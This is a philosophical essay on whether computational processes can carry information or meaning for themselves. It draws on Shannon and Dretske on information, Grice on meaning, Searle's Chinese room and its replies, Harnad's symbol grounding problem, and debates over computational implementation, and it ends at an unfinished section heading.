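# Intentionality in Machines: Can a Computational Process Carry Information for Itself?

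## What separates carrying information from being about something?

A coffee stain on a table carries the information that someone spilled coffee there, but that information means nothing to the stain. When a person thinks of the spilled coffee, the thought is about the coffee, and it is about the coffee for the person thinking it. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the word to medieval philosophers, who took it from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and credit the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano with reviving it in the nineteenth century. Intentionality has no special link with intending to do something. An intention to make coffee has intentionality, but so does a memory of coffee or a fear that there is none left.

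Much of the current interest in this subject comes from computers. Engineers say that the states of a computer's memory stand for prices, places or words. Such a state might be like the stain, like the thought, or not much like either. The word "information" doesn't help much in deciding which, because people use it both for what the stain carries and for what the thinker has in mind.

### How much the stain carries

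The standard measure of information starts from uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considered a variable X that takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and defined its entropy as

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, since nobody needs to look. Shannon also defined a conditional entropy, H(X|Y): the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows the value of a second variable Y. Later writers gave the name mutual information to the difference between the two:

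I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

Suppose a café has 100 tables. Customers have spilled coffee on 50 of them, and the coffee left a stain on 40 of those. The other 60 tables look clean, including 10 that had coffee spilled on them. Before looking at a table, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether coffee was spilled on it. Seeing a stain removes all of that uncertainty. Seeing a clean surface leaves a one-in-six chance of a spill, or about 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the presence or absence of a stain carries about 0.61 bits of information about whether coffee was spilled.

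That number does not specify what the information is. If stains in another café appeared on 80% of the tables that never had coffee and on no others, the mutual information would again be 0.61 bits, but a stain would indicate that a table had not had coffee. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so the coffee carries 0.61 bits about the stain, although we would not normally say that a spill is about the stain it will leave.

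Shannon built his theory for engineers who send messages down noisy wires, so it is not a defect that he set the meaning of the messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver warned in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives the example of a "yes" that was as likely as a "no", which carries one bit whether it answers a question about a car's lights or a marriage proposal.

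### Which fact the stain carries

A theory of aboutness needs to pick out a particular fact, and averages cannot do that. There is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married, as Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, pointed out. His own definition, which he first gave in a 1981 book, applies to single signals. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

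P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The stain passes. Every one of the 40 stained tables had coffee on it, so the probability of past coffee given a stain is 1, against one half beforehand. A clean surface, on the other hand, does not carry the information that nobody spilled coffee. It only makes that likely (five chances in six), which counts for something on Shannon's measure and for nothing on this one.

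Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1, which are easier to see with a lower threshold, such as 0.9. First, a signal could carry the information that the spill was coffee (0.91) and the information that it was hot (0.91) without carrying the information that it was hot coffee, because the probability that it was both can fall below 0.9. Second, information could be lost in copying. A blurry photograph might carry information about the stain, and the stain about the coffee, without the photograph carrying any about the coffee. Third, the threshold would break the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before looking, that the ball is red, and it would be odd to say they have that information.

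An obvious objection is that these probabilities never reach 1 in real life, since tea also leaves brown rings and a prankster could paint one. Dretske replied that every measurement takes some background conditions as fixed. Someone reading a voltmeter, for example, assumes that its spring has not turned to putty. Only possibilities that the fixed conditions leave open count against a signal. Dretske admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. The café example above stipulates that only coffee leaves stains, so a brown ring there carries the information that the spill was coffee, but the same ring might not carry that information in a café that also serves tea.

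Carrying information requires a lawful connection, not just a perfect correlation. If every stained table happened to have a wobbly leg, the stains would still carry no information about legs, because no law connects the two and the coffee would have stained a steady table just as well. Where a lawful connection exists, the information exists "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it", in Dretske's words. The receiver enters the definition only through k, what the receiver already knows, and k can be empty. The stain therefore carries information about coffee in a clear sense that doesn't require the information to be anything for anyone.

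### Natural meaning and the meaning of words

English uses the verb "mean" both for carrying information and for being about something. Smoke means fire, and the word "fire" also means fire, but Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that these are different senses of "means". He compared spots that mean measles with three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. Nobody can consistently say that the spots meant measles but that the patient did not have measles. However, someone can say that the three rings mean the bus is full and add that the conductor has made a mistake. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural.

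Grice traced nonnatural meaning to people's intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Leaving evidence for someone to find is not enough. In one of Grice's cases, a man leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see, and Grice denies that this is nonnatural meaning. Much the same is true of someone who leaves a coffee stain for a housemate to find.

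The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that information in Dretske's sense is a descendant of natural meaning. Both guarantee the fact, so nothing is a natural sign of measles unless measles is present. Thoughts seem to belong with the bus bell instead, since they can be mistaken. But Grice's account of the bell relies on the conductor's intentions, which are already about things. It therefore explains how words and signals get their meaning from minds, but not how minds come to be about anything.

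### What a correlation lacks

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano held that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that every mental phenomenon has something as its object and no physical phenomenon does. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) separates this thesis into two claims, each with apparent counterexamples. The first is that all mental states have intentionality, but pains and itches do not obviously represent anything. The second is that only mental states have it, which is hard to square with words, maps and fuel gauges, since they represent things too.

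Philosophers who doubt the thesis can still accept that intentionality has peculiar features, such as that a thought can be about something that does not exist. In 1911 Brentano remarked that whoever thinks must exist, but that the object of the thinking need not. People have believed in Poseidon and in phlogiston, and these are different beliefs although neither has a real object. Dennett and Haugeland argue against treating an idea in the believer's mind as the true object, because a person who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea cannot be what she wants. A stain, by contrast, cannot carry the information that someone spilled coffee unless someone did.

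Thoughts also present their objects under one description and not another. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler. But a woman who hopes that Jones will marry her sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. (Logicians call such sentences intensional, with an s, which is a different word from "intentional".) Information is also selective to some extent. A compass carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where the polar bears are, even if they all live there, because no law keeps them there. When a law does connect two properties, however, anything that carries information about one also carries information about the other. An instrument that carries information about an electric current therefore carries information about the voltage too, while many people know that a current is flowing without ever having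 thought about voltage.

A belief can also be wrong, as when a customer believes that someone spilled coffee on table nine but nobody did. Dretske insisted that information cannot be false, and that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If a leaking pipe leaves a brown ring on a clean table, the ring has an unusual cause, but it is not wrong about anything. Theories that explain aboutness in terms of information face a well-known difficulty in explaining how a physical state could be wrong, and not merely have an unusual cause.

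Despite these gaps, Dretske credited thermometers and radios with a degree of intentionality, since information already depends to some extent on how things are described. He thought people differ from these instruments in how they process, encode and use what they receive. Treating intentionality as a matter of degree may be right for dependence on description, but it is harder to apply to the other two features. Under his definition, a thermometer has not even a slight ability to carry false information, or information about things that never existed. Dretske accepted that beliefs need something more and called information the raw material of minds, which seems about as much as his definition can support.

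### Vehicles, makers and computers

A fuel gauge represents how full a tank is by the position of its pointer. The position is the vehicle, the physical state that represents, and the content is what it represents, for instance that the tank is half full. The same content can have many vehicles. A printed English sentence, a Chinese one on a screen and a pointer halfway along a dial can all represent a half-full tank. Most of a vehicle's physical properties make no difference to its content. A pointer of a different size or colour would represent the same thing if it were in the same position.

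Suppose the pointer sticks at "full". It no longer carries information about the fuel, because it would stay there whatever was in the tank. Yet a stranded driver could reasonably say that the gauge was wrong. The pointer still has content even though it no longer correlates with the fuel level, and the natural explanation is that the people who make and drive cars use that position to stand for a full tank. Intentionality borrowed in this way is called derived. Speaks defines original intentionality as aboutness that does not come from anything else that has intentionality, and thoughts are the usual candidates. A defender of Brentano can then answer the example of words and maps by restating the thesis as the claim that only mental states have *original* intentionality.

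Computers seem to have only derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people made for their own use. If its text is put into a computer that answers typed questions, naive users may think the machine has thoughts, but it is still a tool, with "no goals of its own" beyond the artificial one of answering correctly. A chess computer seems less like a tool, since it has the goal of beating its user and has internal states that represent the board, but most people will still call it a toy. Dennett and Haugeland find this line of thought persuasive but rightly deny that it is really an argument. It describes how each machine strikes people and gives no reason why something that people built could not have states that are about things in their own right.

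We can describe what a digital computer does without mentioning aboutness. The machine has many parts, each of which settles into one of a few distinct states, usually two, such as a high and a low voltage, which people write as 0 and 1. As Shannon noted, a part with two stable states can store one bit, and N such parts can store N bits. Digital computation changes these states step by step, following rules that depend only on which parts are in which states. A program is a list of instructions for these changes. A program that adds up the prices on a bill will add up distances in the same way.

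### Four readings of "for the system"

Nobody doubts that the states of a computer carry information for the people who use it. The harder question is whether they can carry information for the computer, and "for" has at least four readings here:

- The system uses the information. Some part of it responds to the state, and the system behaves differently as a result.
- The state is right or wrong by the system's own standard, and not just by the standard of a maker or user.
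- The information matters to the system, because something is at stake for it, perhaps its survival.
- The information is present to the system as a conscious subject, so that there is something it is like to have it.

A sunflower or a photocell makes practical use of correlations in its surroundings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't process anything that has meaning. Information can also matter to someone who neither uses it nor is aware of it, as when the faint smell of a gas leak reaches a person asleep in the next room.

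In a healthy adult, though, the four usually occur together, which may be why writers so easily switch from one to another. Grice wrote of spots that meant nothing to one person, "but to the doctor they meant measles". The doctor can act on the spots, can misdiagnose them, presumably cares about the patient, and sees them consciously, and the word "to" covers all of this. The passage on the encyclopedia also switches, from the question of where the machine's meaning comes from to the observation that it has no goals, as though one settled the other. The meaning of "information" can change too, since integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, uses the word for something a system has from its own point of view, while Shannon's measure describes what an observer could learn.

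A hypothetical cleaning robot helps distinguish these readings. Its map divides a flat into 64 squares, eight by eight. Six binary memory cells store the position of its charger, three for the column and three for the row. Whenever the robot docks, its program writes the current square into these cells. When the battery runs low, the program reads the cells and steers the robot towards the recorded square. If the charger is equally likely to be in any square and the record is always up to date, the cells carry 6 bits of mutual information about the charger's position. They also meet Dretske's condition, as the stain does.

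The owner moves the charger to another room while the robot is cleaning, but the robot's six memory cells stay the same. They no longer carry the information that the charger is in the old square, because it is not there. They still guide the wheels, so the robot drives to an empty corner and stops with a flat battery. The owner will say that the robot had the position wrong. That leaves open whether the robot was wrong by any standard but the owner's, whether the robot uses the information when its program reads the cells, and whether the flat battery is bad for the robot or only a nuisance for the owner. It also leaves open whether the robot has any experience.

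## Does running a program give symbols a meaning for the machine?

The cleaning robot's program copies 0s and 1s between memory cells under fixed rules, none of which mentions a charger. In the 1970s some researchers believed that a good enough program of this general kind was all a machine needed to understand things. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, and people have argued about his reasons ever since.

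### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although nobody has told them so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

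Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and can distinguish the characters only by shape. The rule book, which is the program, tells him which characters to hand back when he receives certain others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories.

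The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning into two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

According to Searle, a more sophisticated program would not produce understanding, because a person could follow any set of purely formal rules without understanding anything. He assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so better answers do not refute him. This applies to the progress from Schank's program, which could answer a few questions about restaurants, to chatbots that can hold long conversations in Chinese.

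Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He thought that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and perhaps one with quite different chemistry, as Martians might have. He also allowed that a digital computer could think, if "digital computer" just means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because people fit that description and can think. He denied only that anything could think "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". In his view, intentionality depends on particular causal powers of the brain, though he did not say which ones.

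### The man and the system

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle argued that the system couldn't understand it either, because it would be just a part of the man.

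Searle makes two inferences here, and neither is valid as it stands. In the original room, he infers that the system does not understand because the man, who is part of it, does not. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, though the speaker does. Once the man has memorised the rules, Searle infers that no part of the man understands because the man as a whole does not. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve one if asked. Both inferences rely on an intuition that the system must lack whatever the man lacks.

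Searle tried to support the intuition by saying that his English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese-speaking part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese characters, which nobody disputes. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, argues that if someone asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies would not give Searle's height or breakfast. His memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance is no evidence that nobody understands it.

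The systems reply does not establish that the system understands. A Soviet short story from 1961 describes 1,400 mathematics students who sit in a stadium for four hours, passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The stadium as a whole produced the translation, but that doesn't settle whether it understood Portuguese. Searle also complained that if an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, his stomach may qualify, since it too processes information at some level of description. It seems fair to ask for a principle that separates the room from the stomach, and the systems reply does not supply one. It does show that Searle's second premise, which is about the man, leaves open whether the system understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) takes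 Searle to have set the task of explaining how a system can understand when its central symbol manipulator does not.

### A robot and a brain made of pipes

The room may fail to understand because it has no contact with the things its symbols refer to, such as hamburgers. The robot reply therefore puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see things and move among them. Searle first responded that this concedes his point, since it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend this second response and connect it with Alexander Lerchner's recent attack on embodiment, arguing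 that the camera only delivers more symbols and that the computation performed on them is still formal.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. He thought a computer might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world, and that a little man in the robot's head was the wrong connection. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. A more basic problem with Searle's second response is that he concludes the characters aren't about anything because the man doesn't know what they are about. Information in Dretske's sense exists whether or not anyone knows it, and many philosophers around 1980 were coming to think that what words and thoughts are about also depends on causal connections outside the head. If they are right, a character could be about hamburgers even if the man who copies it doesn't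 know that.

Searle's first response still holds. The same program could run with the camera unplugged, so if plugging it in makes the characters about hamburgers, running the program is not enough to give them that meaning.

A different reply replaces Schank's kind of program with a computer simulation of every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to synapses until the Chinese answers come out. The man does not understand Chinese, and Searle says the pipes don't either, because they reproduce the formal pattern of the firings without the brain's causal power to produce intentional states.

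The evidence about the pipes differs from the evidence about the room, because Searle could report his own ignorance in the room but nobody can report how things are for the pipes. The intuition that plumbing cannot understand resembles one that Leibniz had about three hundred years ago, when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until people could walk around in it as in a mill. He wrote that they would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would presumably find no explanation either. The Churchlands made a similar point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He sees no light because the magnet is moving far too slowly to produce visible waves. A slow, room-sized system might mislead us about understanding in a similar way, though the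 comparison gives no positive reason to think that the pipes understand.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a case in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. She goes on talking as before, but on Searle's view she must at some point stop meaning anything by her words, and it is hard to say when or why. This is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks meaning depends on biology. It doesn't show that strong AI is right, though, because she keeps her eyes, her hands and her history of eating hamburgers, which are not part of any program.

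In 1984 Searle restated his case without the room. He argued that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, while minds have contents, or semantics. Since syntax is not sufficient for semantics, programs are not sufficient for minds. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. His point was that a running computer, unlike a stored program, is a physical system with causes and effects of its own. But a recipe specifies its ingredients, and following it with sand would not produce a cake. A program can run on almost anything, which is why Searle doubted that running one could be enough for a mind. He later went further and denied that syntax is in the physics at all.

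### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, not just one borrowed from the people who interpret them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each character she looks up leads only to more characters, never to what any of them means. If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers have done similar things by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is to be her first language, Harnad thought the task impossible, even with the whole of Chinese literature to help her. A program that handles only symbols is in the same position as someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary.

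*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies graph theory to digital dictionaries. Because definitions are circular, nobody could learn an entire dictionary from definitions alone. But a learner who already knew a smaller set of words, the "grounding kernel", could learn all the rest from definitions. Only the words in this kernel need to get their meaning in some other way.

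Harnad presented Searle's Chinese room as an example of the symbol grounding problem, and people often treat the two as one. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish them in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a paper mainly about language models. Searle asks whether a machine understands, whereas Harnad asks how its symbols could be meaningful, whether or not it understands anything, and thought this problem had a solution. Searle also meant his argument to cover neural networks, while Harnad's problem is about systems that manipulate symbols under explicit rules.

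Harnad proposed building meaning up from the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps an analogue copy of it, which Harnad called an iconic representation. The system can compare two such copies to detect whether two things look alike. It can't yet identify which of them are horses, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys shade into one another. To do that, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the correct names. The system then attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. If it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can combine the two into "zebra = horse & stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

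Harnad's scheme does more than add a camera to Schank's program. Its copies are not symbols, so a man who only shuffled symbols would not be doing everything the system does. But Harnad wrote that an iconic representation no more means a horse than a photograph does, and that even a reliable horse detector with a label has only "an inert taxonomy". On his account, the labels gain meaning when they combine into propositions, such as that a zebra is a striped horse. It is not clear why combining labels should make them about something if they were not about anything before. The feedback is also a difficulty, because the teacher seems to decide what counts as a horse. Harnad's own test was whether the system could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, and he conceded that passing it would not guarantee "subjective meaning". His scheme explains well how a symbol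 could be connected to horses, but it is harder to say whether that connection is enough for the symbol to mean "horse" for the system.

### Storms and calculators

Searle also argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. This is probably the argument of his that people repeat most often.

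Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, answer with the example of a simulated desktop calculator. It is a calculator, because a user who types in 2 + 2 really does get 4. Digital money is also money, but a simulated tikka masala is not a tikka masala. A simulation keeps a thing's abstract organisation but not its material, which is enough for a calculator but not for a storm. Chalmers had earlier proposed that a simulation of X is itself an X if being an X depends only on functional organisation. Chandaria and colleagues are writing about consciousness, and they conclude that Searle assumes his answer rather than arguing for it. The same criticism applies to his use of the storm example against machine understanding.

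However, the calculator is a worse guide to aboutness than it seems. Searle agreed that his adding machine had "calculating capacities", but not that it had any idea that "4" means 4. Dretske argued in 1985 that adding machines don't really add; people add, using the machines. If calculating only means turning numerals into the right numerals, the simulated calculator does calculate, but its numerals needn't be about numbers for the machine. If calculating requires more, it is doubtful that even an ordinary calculator calculates.

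Aboutness might also depend on causal history, as being a footprint does, which would make it unlike both storms and calculation. A perfect copy of a footprint is not a footprint unless a foot made it, and inspecting its material or organisation won't settle whether one did. If aboutness does depend on causal history, a simulated robot in a simulated flat has no states about any real charger, however exactly its program matches a real robot's. If aboutness depends on organisation alone, the simulated robot has whatever aboutness the real one has. If Searle is right that aboutness requires causal powers like the brain's, neither ordinary robots nor simulated ones have it. People who already hold one of these views can find an example that fits it, but the examples give no one else a reason to choose between the views.

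Running its program is not enough to make the cleaning robot's six memory cells about the charger. Its owner could run the same program on a laptop, with no charger anywhere, and type in the numbers by hand. In the real robot, docking with the charger does cause the cells to hold what they hold, but that is not enough either, because the charger can also cause a scratch on the robot's casing, and the scratch is not about the charger.

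## Does the machine fix what it computes, or does an interpreter?

Participants in the Chinese room debate assumed that there is a fact about which program a machine is running. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) decided that he had conceded too much. A computer physically contains voltages, not 0s and 1s, and he argued that the voltages count as 0s and 1s only for someone who treats them that way. If he was right, a computational process can hardly carry information for itself, because there would be no computation without an interpreter.

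### One gate, two functions

Implementation is the relation between a physical process and the abstract computation it carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early account of it in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses under the name "simple mapping account". It relies on a mapping f from physical states to abstract states. Suppose that the laws of physics take a machine from state p to state p′, and that the rules of a computation lead from state A to state A′. The machine implements this step of the computation if

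f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

and it implements the whole computation if the same is true of every step. Someone could let the machine run and then translate its new state into symbols, or translate its old state into symbols and then apply the rule, and the answer would be the same.

A logic gate is a small circuit that turns two inputs into one output. The gate below puts out 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts.

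| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 5 V means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, this is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts means 0, the same circuit is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both mappings satisfy the definition in all four rows, and nothing in the circuit makes one more correct than the other.

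In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) discusses this gate, from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, and a more awkward one from Oron Shagrir. Shagrir's gate responds to three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. Someone who counts the middle range as 0 will find an AND gate, and someone who counts it as 1 will find an OR gate. Both count low as 0 and high as 1, so they disagree about how to group the voltages, not just how to label them.

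### A rock that runs every program

Putnam did much to popularise the view that mental states are computational states, but in 1988 he published an argument against it. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs and criticises that argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

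Take any ordinary object, such as a rock, and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. Let s₁ be the group of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the group for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Now define two broader physical states:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
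b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

During those seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If f maps a to A and b to B, the rock has implemented the automaton. A different automaton requires a different grouping, but a suitable one always exists. So if implementing the right automaton without inputs were enough to have a mind, every rock would have a mind.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock does not produce the required outputs. He argued that anything with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, whatever happens in between. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same form as the program. He said that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

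Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are arbitrary collections rather than real states of the rock, because he doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish natural from unnatural states in a way that would support it.

### What the machine would have done

His own objection is that an automaton's rules cover more than a single run. If the rules lead from A to B, the machine must go into B whenever it is in A, including in circumstances that never arise. The rock's transitions aren't reliable in this way, since a kick at 12:03 would have sent it into a different state. An automaton also usually has states that it doesn't enter on a given run. If the rules lead from one of these states, C, to another state, D, the rock must have a possible condition that corresponds to C and would lead to one corresponding to D. Putnam's construction doesn't supply such a condition, because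 it reproduces only a trace, the list of states that a machine went through on one occasion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Someone reads its successive temperatures as 0, 1, 0, 1, as though the rock were a circuit that keeps inverting its output. In the evening, a rock at the same temperature would cool instead.

Chalmers then showed that Putnam's argument is easy to repair. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in the position someone sets it to. Combinations of clock state and dial position can stand for the automaton's states, with the unused dial positions covering the states that the actual run leaves out. All the conditionals are now true, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

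Taking inputs into account makes it harder for a simple machine to count as performing a complicated computation, but it still can. One machine might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether each number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it meets the definition of performing the second machine's computation.

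Chalmers's solution was to require that the system have separate parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the rules specify how each item depends on the previous list and on the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each item corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the regions affect one another as the rules require. A system could still qualify trivially if every part recorded the whole history of every other part, but with only three parts, these records would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer in 100 steps. The definition excludes ordinary rocks and walls, but Chalmers admitted that it should also exclude these impossibly large systems and left it to others to work out how.

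Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that his more important point would survive. He compared computers to chairs. Explorers might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but an object functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one.

The gate example suggests that he was partly right. Under both mappings, the gate would reliably give the output listed in every row of its table, even for inputs that never occur. On Chalmers's account, it therefore implements both AND and OR. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement several computations and doesn't consider this a problem, because there is still a fact about which ones it implements. For example, no way of assigning 0 and 1 to the voltages makes this gate output 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

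Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This would cause trouble if a system's mental life depended only on what actually happens in it. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. If someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a machine, some of the conditionals about what the machine would do become false, yet it seems odd that this could remove an experience. The puzzle has less force against a theory of computation. A film of a calculator shows the right digits in the right order, but nobody can use it to do a different sum.

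### Computation by mechanism

On a causal account like Chalmers's, everything computes something, because everything has some causal structure. On Gualtiero Piccinini's stricter account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these parts must have the function of processing vehicles by rules that depend on differences within the vehicles, not on what the vehicles are made of. Rocks and hurricanes do not qualify. The account also makes sense of errors. A calculator that malfunctions and gives 5 for 2 + 2 has miscomputed, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed some other function.

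Anderson and Piccinini added a test based on information in 2024. Each physical state that stands for a symbol must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the symbol does. The warming rock fails because its temperature carries too much. Someone who knows the temperature can tell whether a 0 is the first or the second, which they could not tell from the symbol alone.

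The mechanistic account does not mention aboutness, and Piccinini treats what a mechanism computes and what it represents as separate questions. Other philosophers have held that computation requires representation. *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* reports Shagrir's view that content sometimes has to settle what a system computes. If content determines which computation a machine performs, anyone who hopes to explain aboutness through computation has a problem, because the computation cannot also explain where the content comes from.

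Dewhurst accepts that the mechanism doesn't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, but argues that this isn't a problem for a theory of computation. He compares the gate with its mirror image, which puts out 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0 volts. Engineers could use either one as an AND gate. But if a machine contains both, and each receives one input at 0 volts and one at 5, the original gate puts out 0 volts and its mirror image puts out 5. The voltages are enough to distinguish the gates, and Dewhurst thinks this is enough to say what each one computes.

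Dewhurst acknowledges that this view has drawbacks. It gives a gate a definite computational identity but no definite logical one. Two circuits that people use for the same addition may also count as performing different computations, if one responds to three ranges of voltage and the other to two. In the extreme case, no two physical machines would ever compute the same thing, and Dewhurst wasn't sure how to avoid this. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* proposes that a system's most proximal function settles which computation it performs, with no need for representation. If somebody designed the gate, though, one might suspect that its function comes from the designer.

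In practice, the choice may matter less than philosophers' attention to it suggests. Suppose the cleaning robot has two bumpers, each of which puts out 5 volts while the way ahead is clear, and the gate in the table switches on its motor. We can say that the robot drives if the left is clear AND the right is clear, or that it stops if the left is blocked OR the right is blocked. Both describe the same behaviour, so an engineer would gain nothing by arguing for one over the other.

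### Lerchner's mapmaker

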